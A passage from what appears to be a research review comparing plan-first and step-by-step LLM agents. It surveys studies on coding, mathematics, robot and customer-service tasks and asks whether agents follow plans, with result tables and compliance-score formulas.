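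The main cause was early stopping. After a message that a step had succeeded, a model working step by step tended to declare the task finished, even if it had not done everything the user asked. Two results fit this explanation. GPT-4 did better step by step on tasks that needed a single tool (84.3% against 78.6%) and fell behind only on tasks with a second or third step. Its step-by-step accuracy dropped from 61.7% to 51.9% when Ma and colleagues gave it the results of each call, instead of telling it only whether its output was in a readable format. Planning the whole task first also used about a quarter as many input tokens, roughly 2,200 per task against 8,900.

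These models are old, and developers can train or prompt a model not to stop after its first success. The tasks also favoured full plans, because Ma and colleagues first sampled a sequence of tools and then had GPT-4 write a request to fit it, so no task needed a plan that changed with the results. The gap was smaller for the stronger models they tested. The near-tie two years later may continue this trend, though the tasks and scoring are too different to be sure.

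Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Select-Then-Decompose* that the better approach depends on the task. They ran GPT-4o-mini five times on each of several benchmarks, comparing ReAct, an interleaved method, with "plan and execute", which breaks up the task first. On HotpotQA, planning first scored 63.0% and ReAct 53.3%. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, planning first scored 82.5% and ReAct 89.9%. They argue that code benefits from repeated refinement, while mathematics benefits from a steady line of reasoning worked out in advance.

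Liu and colleagues tested ReAct without external tools, which removed its main advantage. Without tools, an interleaved agent gets no new information between steps and can only reread its own work. On HotpotQA, it did worse than the same model answering directly, which scored 60.3%, and planning first did no better than an ordinary chain of thought, at 63.2%. The study is about the order in which a model should reason through a problem, so its results apply only loosely to tool use.

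It recommends letting a model pick the method for each question, check the answer, and switch to another method if confidence is low. On HumanEval, this approach scored 88.6% with about 850 tokens per problem, compared with 87.2% and about 2,800 tokens when the first method was chosen at random. In a separate test on mathematics problems, Liu and colleagues paired planners and executors of three sizes. A larger executor raised accuracy more than a larger planner did.

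### When early results decide the next step

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives developers the usual advice to act step by step on exploratory tasks and to plan first when the task is well defined and the tools are known. A task is exploratory if the agent can't know which steps it needs until it has seen some results. Suppose a user asks which of the companies Google has bought now has the most employees. An agent with KQA Pro's tools can plan every step in advance, because one tool can take a whole list of companies and select the largest. An agent with only a web search has to find the list first, and until then it doesn't know how many searches to plan or for which names.

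A full planner can fill such gaps by guessing, but the plan works only if every guess is right. If a plan rests on three independent guesses, each with an 80% chance of being right, all three will be right about half the time. If each has a 20% chance, all three will be right less than 1% of the time. The planner then has to replan after almost every step, so it is working step by step anyway, but with a failed action before each new look at the results.

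Chen and colleagues' survey suggests that whether to plan the whole task first or decide one step at a time depends on how predictable the environment is. They read the result of Otani and colleagues as a challenge to acting step by step by default, but consider the effect of predictability itself an open question. Nobody seems to have tested it cleanly with tool-calling agents. A clean test would keep the model, the tools and the number of steps fixed, and vary only how much the later steps depend on earlier results.

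Some evidence from neighbouring fields favours deciding one step at a time, as expected. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that, in household robot tasks with incomplete information, ReAct had a success rate of 45%, compared with 32% and 33% for two systems with explicit planners. But those systems use symbolic planning or estimates of the room's hidden state, so they differ from ReAct in much more than how far ahead they plan.

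For web browsing, *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (Shahnovsky and Dror, 2026) reports success rates of 38.4% for a step-by-step agent and 36.3% for one that plans in advance, both using GPT-4o-mini. These totals should be treated with caution because they can't be averages of the paper's success rates for individual websites, none of which is above 13%. Unlike the full planner that Otani and colleagues tested, the planning agent also chose one action at a time with its plan in view.

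*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring this difference, using two text-based worlds. In one, the agent knows which of nine rooms holds a coin but not how the rooms connect. In the other, it has to find an object in a house and move it somewhere else. A cautious agent planned only as far as its observations allowed, while a bold one made assumptions about what it didn't know and planned all the way to the goal. Across three models, the two solved similar shares of the problems. In the coin game, the bold agents made many more failed attempts, and without hints about the layout they needed almost as many model calls as the cautious ones. With reliable hints, such as how often one room lies to the west of another, they needed about 40% fewer.

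That agrees with the arithmetic of guessing, although only the bold agents received the hints, so the 40% combines the effect of the hints with the effect of committing to a long plan. The similar success rates are weak evidence that bold planning is safe in other settings, because a rejected move in these games changed nothing and the agents had enough attempts to recover from wrong guesses. An agent that pays the wrong airline may not get its money back, and Huang and colleagues recommend the cautious approach where failures are serious or irreversible.

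## Task completion with and without a plan the agent writes itself

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closest to a clean test of an agent with and without its own plan. For *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, they wrote a coding agent from scratch so that they could remove its planning without changing the rest.

### A to-do list for a coding agent

With planning on, the instructions require the agent to start any task of about three steps or more by calling `update_plan`, a tool like the one in Codex that stores a to-do list. Each item has a short description, such as "Fix the parser in foo.py", and a status of pending, in progress or completed. The harness shows the model the current list before every turn, so it stays visible even after the harness shortens older messages. The agent can rewrite the list at any time. With planning off, the agent has no planning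 instructions, reminders, list or tool.

The agent without a plan still works in a ReAct loop, so it can plan in its thoughts. Fan and colleagues therefore attribute their results to this particular scaffold rather than to planning in general. The agents also used unequal amounts of computation, since both could take up to 300 steps but the number they took differed greatly.

The tasks came from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from GitHub, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Three of the four models were versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the fourth was Mistral-Medium-3.5, with 128 billion. In each pair below, the first figure is without planning and the second is with it. Success rates are percentages, and costs are averages per task.

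| Model | SWE-Bench success | SWE-Bench cost | Terminal-Bench success | Terminal-Bench cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6 / 25.2 | $0.02 / $0.09 | 9.0 / 13.5 | $0.08 / $0.14 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6 / 44.0 | $0.25 / $0.34 | 28.1 / 28.1 | $0.38 / $0.28 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8 / 65.8 | $3.31 / $2.33 | 46.1 / 44.9 | $2.52 / $2.43 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 69.0 / 68.6 | $4.65 / $3.14 | 39.3 / 37.1 | $3.71 / $2.22 |

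Planning nearly doubled the smallest model's success rate on SWE-Bench, the only statistically significant difference in success between planning and no planning. For the two strongest models, the largest Nemotron and Mistral, planning cut the cost on SWE-Bench by about 30%. With planning, Nemotron solved ten fewer of the 500 SWE-Bench issues and one fewer Terminal-Bench task, while Mistral solved two fewer on each benchmark. Each agent tried each task only once, so differences this small could easily be chance.

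Fan and colleagues write that planning raises success for weaker models, but only the smallest, the 30B model, improved. With planning, the 120B model solved 13 fewer issues on SWE-Bench and the same number of tasks on Terminal-Bench. Even with a plan, the 30B model solved only about half as many SWE-Bench issues as the 120B model did without one.

### When the agents stopped

The 30B model's main problem was that it stopped too soon. Without planning, half of its runs on SWE-Bench ended within five turns, and 68.6% ended before it had edited any code. With planning, the median run lasted 40 turns and only 27.8% ended without an edit.

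The plan doesn't seem to have improved the edits. Among runs that changed code, about 43% of those without a plan solved the issue, compared with 35% of those with one. The few runs that reached an edit without a plan were probably on easier issues, so the comparison isn't a fair measure of edit quality. Still, it suggests that the gain came from keeping the agent working until it edited the code. An instruction not to stop before changing the code might have achieved much of that gain, but the experiment didn't test this.

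Nor does it have a comparison at equal cost. The 30B model's runs with planning cost roughly four times as much, so the same money would have paid for about four attempts without a plan. If the attempts were independent, and if something could pick out the one that worked, they would solve

$$1 - (1 - 0.136)^4 \approx 0.44$$

or 44% of the issues. Real attempts would do worse, because a model that stops early on an issue once will probably do so again, and it isn't easy to tell a correct fix from a plausible one. Still, planning may not be the best use of the extra computation.

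Without a plan, the strongest models had the opposite problem and kept checking their work after they had fixed the code. Planning reduced the median run from 108 turns to 74 for the largest Nemotron and from 68 to 53 for Mistral, and most of the turns it removed were checks after an edit. GPT-5.5 sorted the turns into types and agreed with human annotators about 94% of the time. Completing every item on the plan presumably gives the model a reason to stop. Some of the removed checks might have caught real mistakes, but the drop in success rate is too small to tell.

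With planning, the share of the 120B model's SWE-Bench runs that ended without an edit rose from 15.6% to 24.4%, and the cost rose too. On Terminal-Bench, planning cut off many of the model's longest runs and reduced the cost by about a quarter. Fan and colleagues explain the Terminal-Bench costs by saying that planning prolongs runs that would have ended too early and shortens those that would have gone on too long, so the net effect on cost depends on which kind of run a model has more of.

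### Longer and longer chains of mathematical tools

*TOOLMATH* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests a plan that the model writes once, before the first tool call, whereas the coding agent could revise its list throughout the task. Its benchmark is built from MATH, a collection of competition problems with worked solutions. A language model read each solution and turned its reusable steps into tools, which are small Python functions such as one that lists the common divisors of two integers. The agent sees each tool's name, description and input types, but never its code. The benchmark has 7,699 questions and 12,369 tools. Each question comes with the tools taken from its own solution, and the experimenters can add distractor tools.

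Each question also has a number of "hops", which is close to the depth that Otani and colleagues measured, except that here a language model estimates it from the official solution.

Choi and colleagues compared methods on a harder set of 329 questions, for which people wrote 362 tools by hand. The agents that used tools had only the intended ones. One agent answered without tools, and one used ReAct without a planning stage. A third used tree search. It chose one action at a time, and when an attempt failed it could go back to an earlier point and had to try something different. The fourth, Plan+ReAct, first wrote a numbered plan of up to seven steps that named the tools but included no calculations. It then worked through the problem in the ReAct format with the plan supplied, and had to flag any departure from it. ReAct and Plan+ReAct each had up to 16 steps to solve the problem, not counting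 the call that wrote the plan.

The table gives accuracy in percent, with ReAct first and Plan+ReAct second.

| Hops | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 / 20 | 0 / 60 | 20 / 40 |
| 3 | 37 / 35 | 30 / 23 | 45 / 60 |
| 4 | 29 / 23 | 42 / 42 | 48 / 62 |
| 5 | 37 / 34 | 30 / 22 | 48 / 54 |
| 6 | 25 / 29 | 37 / 34 | 51 / 59 |
| 7 | 45 / 59 | 41 / 55 | 68 / 77 |
| 8 or more | 0 / 23 | 46 / 23 | 46 / 69 |

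Choi and colleagues conclude that the methods differ little on short chains and that planning holds up best on long ones. This is a fair description of the average, but results varied considerably by model. GPT-4o-mini fits the pattern well. Qwen did better with a plan at every length. Llama mostly did no better with a plan, and at eight or more hops its accuracy halved.

The groups at either end are also very small. All the reported rates for eight or more hops are multiples of one thirteenth, which suggests a group of 13 questions, and the seven-hop rates suggest 22. On these 35 questions combined, GPT-4o-mini answered 10 correctly with ReAct and 16 with a plan, Qwen answered 21 with ReAct and 26 with a plan, and Llama answered 15 with either method. Llama did best with tree search, answering 18 correctly.

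On questions with three or four hops, GPT-4o-mini was more accurate with no tools (47% and 42%) than with any of the three methods that used them. Its gain from planning therefore began only on longer questions, which it could no longer answer reliably by itself.

### Whether the benchmark favours planning

Choi and colleagues also used Plan+ReAct to validate the benchmark, which could have biased the comparison. They ran each question with seven models, including all three in the table, and kept it if at least one model successfully called an intended tool and reached the right answer. People inspected each question that failed and repaired the tools if necessary, and the repaired version was checked again.

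This probably favours planning on the main set of questions, because a question that plain ReAct could solve but Plan+ReAct couldn't would be more likely to drop out than one that Plan+ReAct could solve but plain ReAct couldn't.

The hard set could be biased for or against planning. It consists of questions for which Plan+ReAct had failed to produce a valid solution with the automatically written tools, which puts planning at a disadvantage. But if people then adjusted the handwritten tools until Plan+ReAct succeeded, that would favour planning. Choi and colleagues state only that they validated those tools separately. They could have avoided the problem by running the check with every method in the comparison and keeping a question if any of them solved it.

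### From no plan to an enforced plan

A plan can fail to help because the agent loses track of it or doesn't follow it. *Bridging Thought and Action* (Mahmud, Dhurubo et al., 2026) tested these possibilities separately on an agent that controls a mobile robot. Before the robot acts, a component called the MetaTool has the model write its intended tool calls in pseudo-code (an informal version of program code).

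The simulation compared four versions of the agent. The first has no explicit plan. The second is prompted to break down the task, but the breakdown isn't stored, so the model may write a different one later. In the third, the MetaTool's plan stays in the model's notes for the whole task, but the agent may depart from it. The fourth keeps the plan in the notes too, but limits the agent to the tool that the plan names for the current step, unless it replans. In every version with a plan, the same model writes it and carries it out.

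The agent was given three kinds of task: answering a question about the building's rules, finding a laboratory from a description and leading the user there, and remembering a red shelf and guiding the user back to it after some unrelated conversation. Each model had 20 trials of each kind, so the figures below are successes out of 60. They are sums of the published counts, because a few of the published percentages don't match those counts (17 out of 20 appears as 80%, for example).

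| Model | No plan | Plan not stored | Plan kept in view | Plan enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36 | 49 | 51 | 50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 25 | 31 | 33 | 43 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 34 | 38 | 44 | 49 |
| Kimi-K2 | 42 | 45 | 48 | 51 |

All four models did better with a plan than without one. Nearly all of GPT-4o's improvement came from the first change, and enforcing the plan added nothing. GPT-OSS-20B, the weakest of the four, gained more from enforcement than from the two earlier changes combined. It seems that GPT-4o could follow a plan unaided, while GPT-OSS-20B needed the software to enforce it.

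Keeping the plan in view matters less than Mahmud and colleagues suggest. Across all four models, agents succeeded in 176 of 240 trials with the plan in view and 163 without it, a difference that could be chance. Mahmud and colleagues call their results indicative rather than statistically significant, and the trials repeat a small range of tasks. They also didn't equalise computation, and the agent with no plan didn't have to write one.

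The MetaTool's plans are lists of tool calls, so this isn't a test of natural-language plans. Enforcing a plan also takes away most of the model's choices. In that respect, the fourth version is more like the full planner that Otani and colleagues tested than a ReAct agent with a plan in its prompt.

Mahmud and colleagues also tried the complete system on a real robot, with GPT-OSS-120B as the model. It succeeded in 30 of 40 trials, against 23 for the original agent. In 40 trials of the laboratory task, repeated calls fell from 19.0% of all calls to 6.1%, and invalid or failed calls fell from 21.7% to 8.1%. The average time fell from 90 seconds to 84, so writing the plan didn't slow the robot down. The drop in repeated calls would be expected if the plan keeps the agent from repeating steps without making progress, and it is much clearer than the rise in successes.

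### Finding the right tools among thousands

In all of these tests, the agent had a short list of tools. A plan might be more useful when the agent has to find the tools first. In *ToolSearcher* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2026), the agent uses a search engine to look through about 16,000 tools and must pick the right set for each request.

Dai and colleagues compared several ways of training small models to find the tools a request needs. One of them, ToolQP, breaks the request into sub-tasks and uses this plan to guide its searches. The model writes the plan itself, but it learned how from examples by GPT-4.1-mini. Six other methods use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and don't build the search around such an explicit plan. The comparison uses F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and unnecessary tools.

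ToolQP scored 0.440 with Qwen2.5-7B, ahead of two of the six other methods, and 0.474 with Qwen3-4B, ahead of three. ToolSearcher itself scored highest with both models, at 0.513 and 0.531. On the most demanding requests, which can combine tools from different categories, ToolQP ranked first with Qwen3-4B (0.314, against 0.284 for ToolSearcher) and second with Qwen2.5-7B.

That is consistent with planning helping more on tasks with more parts, but it is weak evidence because the methods also differ in what their training rewards. And an agent that chooses the right tools may still fail to complete the task with them.

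### Reasoning models that may already have a plan

*Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) indirectly tests whether a written plan adds less when a model can already plan in its hidden reasoning. The researchers ran ReAct agents with and without written thoughts between actions on simulated household jobs, online shopping and HotpotQA questions, with 55 tasks in each set. As in the original ReAct experiments, the thoughts could contain plans but also much else. The table shows how many more or fewer tasks each model completed without written thoughts.

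| Model | Type | Household | Shopping | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-70B | ordinary | −4 | +4 | +2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ordinary | −6 | +9 | +1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | reasoning | +3 | +7 | +7 |

The two reasoning models give mixed evidence on whether hidden reasoning makes written thoughts unnecessary. Without written thoughts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on all three task sets, but DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse on all three. The ordinary models did worse without them only on the household jobs, where the agent has to work through sub-goals and remember what it has already done. On shopping, they did better without them. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the value of reasoning depends on the task, and their figures support that better than a simple division between ordinary and reasoning models. Many of the differences are only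 a few tasks, so even the pattern for DeepSeek-R1 might not appear again if the experiment were repeated.

Reasoning models can also write much better plans. On problems that required a sequence of actions to reach a goal, DeepSeek-R1 got 93.6% right and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 90.9%, while GPT-4o got 20.0%. A reasoning model's plan is more likely to be worth following, but the model is also more likely to have worked it out already, before writing it down.

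Zhou and colleagues found that reasoning models, when planning in hidden reasoning, sometimes wrote out several future steps with imagined results and never consulted the real environment. In a test of calling tools with the right arguments, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both scored 16.2%, compared with 83% to 89% for the three non-reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low scores to the models inventing data when no live results were available. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also a reasoning model, scored 86.5%. These models date from 2024 or early 2025, and their successors may well behave differently.

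### Why weaker models don't always gain more

The other studies give less support than the coding experiment to the idea that weak models need a plan and strong ones don't. Llama 3-8B was by far the weakest of the three models on ToolMATH's main set of questions, yet it gained the least from planning on the hard set. In the robot experiment, GPT-4o gained more than any other model when it went from no plan to a plan it was free to ignore.

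A weak model has more room to improve, but it also has to write the plan. Whether planning helps may depend on how good the plan needs to be. Nemotron-3 30B mostly failed by stopping before it had finished, and even a mediocre to-do list can remind an agent that work remains. A bad step in the plan does more harm in a mathematics problem with eight dependent steps. If so, a plan should help when the agent can write one good enough to prevent the mistakes it tends to make. None of these experiments was designed to test this, which would require varying the type of failure separately from the strength of the model.

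The strongest models are also missing from the direct comparisons. The best model Fan and colleagues tested solved 69% of the SWE-Bench issues, and Choi and colleagues compared planning with plain ReAct only on the three older, smaller models. Choi and colleagues also ran GPT-5 on ToolMATH's main set, but always with the planning stage. It answered 99.2% of the questions correctly and called a tool on only 3.9% of them, so a plan for using the tools could hardly have made a difference.

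## Whether agents follow the plans they are given

Unlike the strictest version of the robot agent, most agents have no software that enforces the plan. The plan is only text in the prompt, so the model can depart from it.

### A shrinking part of the context

The model chooses each action based on its whole context, and the plan's share of that context falls as the agent works. Suppose the plan takes up 100 tokens, the other instructions take up 3,000, and each step adds 200. The plan is then 3.2% of the context before the first action and 0.8% after 50 steps. It may still have a strong influence, since a short instruction such as "never delete files" can govern a very long run. But models tend to underuse information in long inputs, according to research cited in *MEMENTO* (2026), a paper on managing what agents keep in their context.

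Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, looked for the plan's influence inside the model. They had Llama-3.1-70B carry out household tasks in a text game and asked it for a step-by-step plan before its second action. Then they replayed the same actions and observations to the model with the request for a plan and the plan itself cut out. Before each action, they compared the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that it computes internally before it writes anything. With $h$ for the state when the plan is present and $h'$ for the state when it is absent, their measure is

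$$1 - \cos(h, h')$$

which is zero when the two states point in the same direction. Over 80 tasks, it averaged 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second, so most of the difference was gone after a single step.

This doesn't show that the model had forgotten the plan. The replay kept the thoughts the model had written with the plan in view, so both versions still contained some of the plan's content. The two histories also differed in length. In a smaller test with Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, the difference grew during the run.

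Mehta and Datta also tested what happens when an agent loses most of its history, as it may when the context window fills up. Llama succeeded in 56.7% of 150 runs with the full history. When the software kept only the basic instructions and the last four messages, the success rate fell to 22.0%. It was 20.7% when the software also kept the plan, and 24.7% when it occasionally reminded the agent of the plan. The plan apparently helped little because the agent couldn't tell which steps it had already done.

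### A score for following the plan

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of whether agents follow the plans they are given. It covers 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a model work on software issues by itself. The runs used two reasoning models (GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1), a general-purpose model (DeepSeek-V3) and a small coding model (Devstral-small). Most of the analysis uses 497 of the 500 issues in SWE-Bench Verified.

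SWE-agent's instructions normally include a plan with four phases:

- Navigation (N): find and read the relevant code.
- Reproduction (R): write a test that fails because of the bug.
- Patch (P): edit the code.
- Validation (V): test the edited code.

Software assigned each of the agent's actions to a phase. On a sample of 320 actions, its labels agreed almost perfectly with those of two human annotators.

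The compliance score has three parts. Let $\Phi$ be the set of phases in the plan and $S$ the set of phases that occur in the run. Coverage is the share of the plan's phases that the agent carried out at least once:

$$C = \frac{|\Phi \cap S|}{|\Phi|}$$

For order, the software notes the step at which each phase first occurs and finds the largest group of phases whose first occurrences follow the plan's order. If that group has $L$ phases, then

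$$O = \frac{L}{|\Phi|}$$

Fidelity falls if the agent adds phases that aren't in the plan:

$$F = \frac{|\Phi|}{|\Phi \cup S|}$$

The overall score is the geometric mean of the three, $(C \cdot O \cdot F)^{1/3}$. It equals 1 for perfect compliance and drops sharply if any one part is very low.

In one run that Liu and colleagues describe, the agent spent steps 1 to 4 trying to reproduce the bug before it had looked at the code. It navigated in steps 5 to 7, started patching at step 8 and started validating at step 10. The first occurrences of N, R, P and V are therefore 5, 1, 8 and 10. Reproduction, patch and validation are in the right order (1, 8, 10), but navigation came too late, so $O = 3/4$. The agent covered all four phases and added none, so $C$ and $F$ are both 1, and the score is

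$$(1 \times 0.75 \times 1)^{1/3} \approx 0.91$$

The agent didn't fix the bug. In another failed run, it went straight from navigation to patching, then submitted its work. Coverage and order are both 2/4, which gives a score of about 0.63.

A skipped phase lowers both coverage and order, so it reduces the score more than a misplaced phase does. An agent that skips only reproduction scores 0.83, even if the bug was so obvious that a test was unnecessary. GPT-5 mini often did this on easy issues and followed the plan more closely on hard ones.

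For Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, the runs that fixed the issue had significantly higher scores than those that didn't. DeepSeek-V3's difference could easily be due to chance, and so could GPT-5 mini's, which was in the opposite direction. Even the significant results don't show that following the plan caused the success, because a run that stops early will both fail and miss some phases, and many of DeepSeek-R1's runs stopped early.

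### Removing, changing and repeating the plan

Better evidence comes from changing the plan. Besides the standard plan and no plan, Liu and colleagues tested six variations. Two left out reproduction or validation. Two added a step, either running the project's existing tests at the start and end or writing a summary of the changes before submitting. One put the patch before reproduction, and one repeated the standard plan every five steps.

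All four models solved fewer issues without the plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, probably because they mostly followed a similar workflow anyway. The two DeepSeek models tended to do only the navigation and patching steps, and their success rates fell substantially. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest drop, although it had followed the plan least closely when it had one. Liu and colleagues infer that a plan can guide an agent's reasoning even when the agent doesn't carry out the steps.

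Formatting errors could also explain part of DeepSeek-R1's drop in the runs without a plan. The model often wrote tool calls as plain text instead of in the required format, and SWE-agent ended the run after repeated errors. This happened on 349 issues when the plan left out reproduction and on 413 when it added a closing summary. A request for a summary has no obvious connection with the format of a tool call, so almost any change to the prompt may have caused these errors in this model. Liu and colleagues give no count for the runs without a plan.

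They conclude that a plan with a phase missing is worse than no plan. This is convincing for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which often wrote a reproduction test when they had no plan. When the plan went straight from navigation to the patch, they wrote one less consistently and solved notably fewer issues. It looks as though they followed the plan as a complete list of steps and so skipped a useful one. GPT-5 mini also did much worse when the plan left out validation, because it then submitted faulty patches that it would otherwise have caught.

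The conclusion doesn't hold for every model. DeepSeek-V3's performance dropped substantially with no plan but only slightly with the plan that omitted validation, a phase it tended to skip anyway. DeepSeek-R1 did very badly with both incomplete plans, but the malformed calls make its results hard to use.

Adding good advice didn't reliably help either. Telling models to run the existing tests first barely changed the success of GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which already ran them without being told to. DeepSeek-V3's success fell, apparently because the long test output led it to try to fix the test environment instead of looking for the bug. The closing summary had little effect on any model except DeepSeek-R1. Moving the patch forward seemed to help DeepSeek-V3 slightly, but the change became negligible (38.3% to 38%) once Liu and colleagues allowed for randomness.

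Repeating the plan every five steps raised success for all four models, but the compliance score rose only for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the others. Liu and colleagues think the reminders kept agents from doing irrelevant work, such as exploring unrelated directories. The score would not reflect much of that improvement, since it depends only on which phases occur and when each first appears. The benefit may depend on the length of the task. When Mehta and Datta repeatedly put the plan back into the context on 30 household tasks, the number solved changed by at most one.

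### Issues that agents solved only without the plan

Overall success fell without the plan, but each model solved some issues that it had failed to solve with the plan: 34 for GPT-5 mini, 28 for Devstral-small, 23 for DeepSeek-V3 and 11 for DeepSeek-R1. The plan may have done harm in these cases, or the agent may have been luckier the second time.

To reduce the effect of luck, Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times and kept only the issues that a model solved every time or never. That left between 287 and 401 issues, depending on the model. The total number solved only without the plan fell from 96 to 31: four for GPT-5 mini, 16 for Devstral-small, four for DeepSeek-V3 and seven for DeepSeek-R1. Luck may still explain some of the 31, because an agent with a one-in-four chance of solving an issue would fail three times in a row 42% of the time.

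In the cases the researchers inspected, the plan led the agent to write a reproduction test, but the test was wrong, and the agent kept changing its patch to pass it. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. A plan may therefore hurt by requiring a step the agent can't do well.

The agent may also have known the answer already, from seeing the benchmark's issues or fixes in training. Epoch AI, a research group, rates the risk of this contamination as high. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 266 issues from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder and less contaminated set. Average compliance was 13% lower, and agents often gave up on writing reproduction tests. But the models solved almost none of these issues, so the evidence about success still comes from the older benchmark.

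### Why removing a plan can show so little

Devstral-small performed only slightly worse when its plan was removed. It may ignore plans, or it may follow them but would have done much the same without one. *The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026) separates these explanations by comparing two plans that call for different actions. The "trap" is concluding that an agent doesn't respond to plans because removing them has little effect.

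The tasks came from simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, and from the office, travel and banking tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark. In each of 160 tasks, the researchers picked a point where the agent had two useful things to look up and could look them up in either order. In one task, a customer wants to change one order and cancel another. Plan A starts with the order to be changed, plan B starts with the order to be cancelled, and the rest of the text is identical. Most runs ended as soon as the agent looked up either item.

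Let $p_A$ be the probability that the agent looks up item A first. The effect of switching the priority and the effect of having plan A at all are

$$D = p_A(\text{plan A}) - p_A(\text{plan B}), \qquad R = p_A(\text{plan A}) - p_A(\text{no plan})$$

On the shop tasks, GPT-5.6-Luna chose A in 90.9% of runs with plan A, 84.9% with no plan and 0.3% with plan B. So $D$, the difference between plan A and plan B, is 90.6 percentage points, and $R$, the difference between plan A and no plan, is only 6.0. Because the model already chose A so often without a plan, $R$ could have been at most 15.1 points. Across both models (GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.4-mini) and all three kinds of task, $D$ ranged from 67 to 99 points and $R$ from 6 to 24.

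The model's default choice can depend on trivial details. In a further test with 40 shop and airline tasks, Li and colleagues reversed the list of the customer's orders or reservations. Without a plan, Luna chose A on the shop tasks 96.7% of the time with the original list and never with the reversed one. The measured effect of having plan A therefore rose from 3.3 percentage points to 100, though the plan and the model were the same. Switching the priority moved the choice by 100 points with either list.

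Agents didn't follow the priority in every task. In a Paris hotel task, Luna looked up prices first in every run, even when the plan put ratings first. Following a priority is also different from following a multi-step plan. When Li and colleagues cut the plan to its one sentence about what to do first, that sentence moved the choice by 87 to 100 points on the shop and airline tasks, about as much as the full plan did.

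### Following a plan and gaining from it

Li and colleagues then let agents finish their tasks. They ran 1,080 trials across 40 tasks and added a third model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The table shows how much switching the priority affected the agents' first choice, in percentage points, and the percentage of tasks they completed.

| Tasks | Model | Switching effect | No plan | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
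| Shop | GPT-5.6-Luna | 93.3 | 80.0 | 77.8 | 75.6 |
| Shop | GPT-5.4-mini | 82.2 | 75.6 | 75.6 | 68.9 |
| Shop | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.8 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 80.0 |
| Airline | GPT-5.6-Luna | 94.9 | 61.5 | 66.7 | 59.0 |
| Airline | GPT-5.4-mini | 94.9 | 61.5 | 59.0 | 64.1 |
| Airline | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 30.8 | 30.8 | 33.3 |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.6-Luna | 91.7 | 83.3 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4-mini | 83.3 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
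| AgentDojo | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33.3 | 100.0 | 86.1 | 80.6 |

With a plan, the success rate changed by between −19.4 and +8.3 percentage points compared with no plan. It rose in five of the 18 comparisons, fell in ten and stayed the same in three. For the shop and airline tasks, every 95% confidence interval included or touched zero. Each success rate comes from at most 45 runs, so the experiment could have missed a useful gain or a real loss. The largest drop was for Gemini on AgentDojo, where it completed every task without a plan, so it could not improve. On the airline tasks, Gemini used about 50% more tokens with either plan, but its success rate was nearly the same.

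Agents can follow a plan closely and still gain little from it. The gain is roughly the share of runs in which the plan changes the agent's behavior, multiplied by how much the change improves the chance of success. Li and colleagues deliberately chose pairs of lookups that could come in either order, so the plan often changed the agent's behavior, but the change probably had almost no effect on success. The rest of the plan added little new information. The plan for the Paris hotels mostly restated the task, which was to compare four hotels, pick the highest-rated one under the price limit, and put a reminder in the calendar.

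In the question about Google and the parent company of Instagram, a plan that starts with Instagram would change the first call of any agent that normally starts with Google, but not the answer. A plan that includes the step from Instagram to Meta helps only an agent that would otherwise forget that step. If the agent forgets it in one run out of ten, following the plan perfectly can raise its success rate by at most ten percentage points. If the plan leaves Meta out, an agent that follows it faithfully will do worse than one that ignores it.

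A high compliance score is therefore no evidence that a plan is useful. The agent may have followed a plan it didn't need, or a bad plan it should have ignored.

### From supplied plans to self-written ones

Experimenters can change a single phase or word of a supplied plan and leave everything else alone. This is how we know that text in the prompt can redirect an agent and that an incomplete plan can suppress useful work. When an agent writes its own plan, the same model produces the plan and the actions, so a match between them may only mean that both reflect what the model was going to do anyway. For the same reason, removing the plan may change very little. A better test would be to alter the agent's own plan before it acts and see whether its actions change too.

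The results so far may not carry over to self-written plans for other reasons too. SWE-agent's standard plan is the same for every issue and names no file or function, whereas an agent's own plan can be specific to the task, like the to-do lists in the coding experiment by Fan and colleagues. Li and colleagues put their plans in a developer message, which applications use to instruct a model, and a model may give that message more weight than a plan it wrote a few steps earlier. Because both studies gave agents their plans, neither tests whether agents can write good ones.

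Scoring is harder as well, because a self-written plan has no fixed phases and the agent may revise it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) uses a language model as the judge and tells it to ignore the plan's quality and the final result. Extra actions don't count against the agent unless they displace a planned step. If the agent explicitly replans, the judge compares its later actions with the new plan. This is fair to an agent that learns something while working, but an agent could score well by rewriting its plan every time it strayed.

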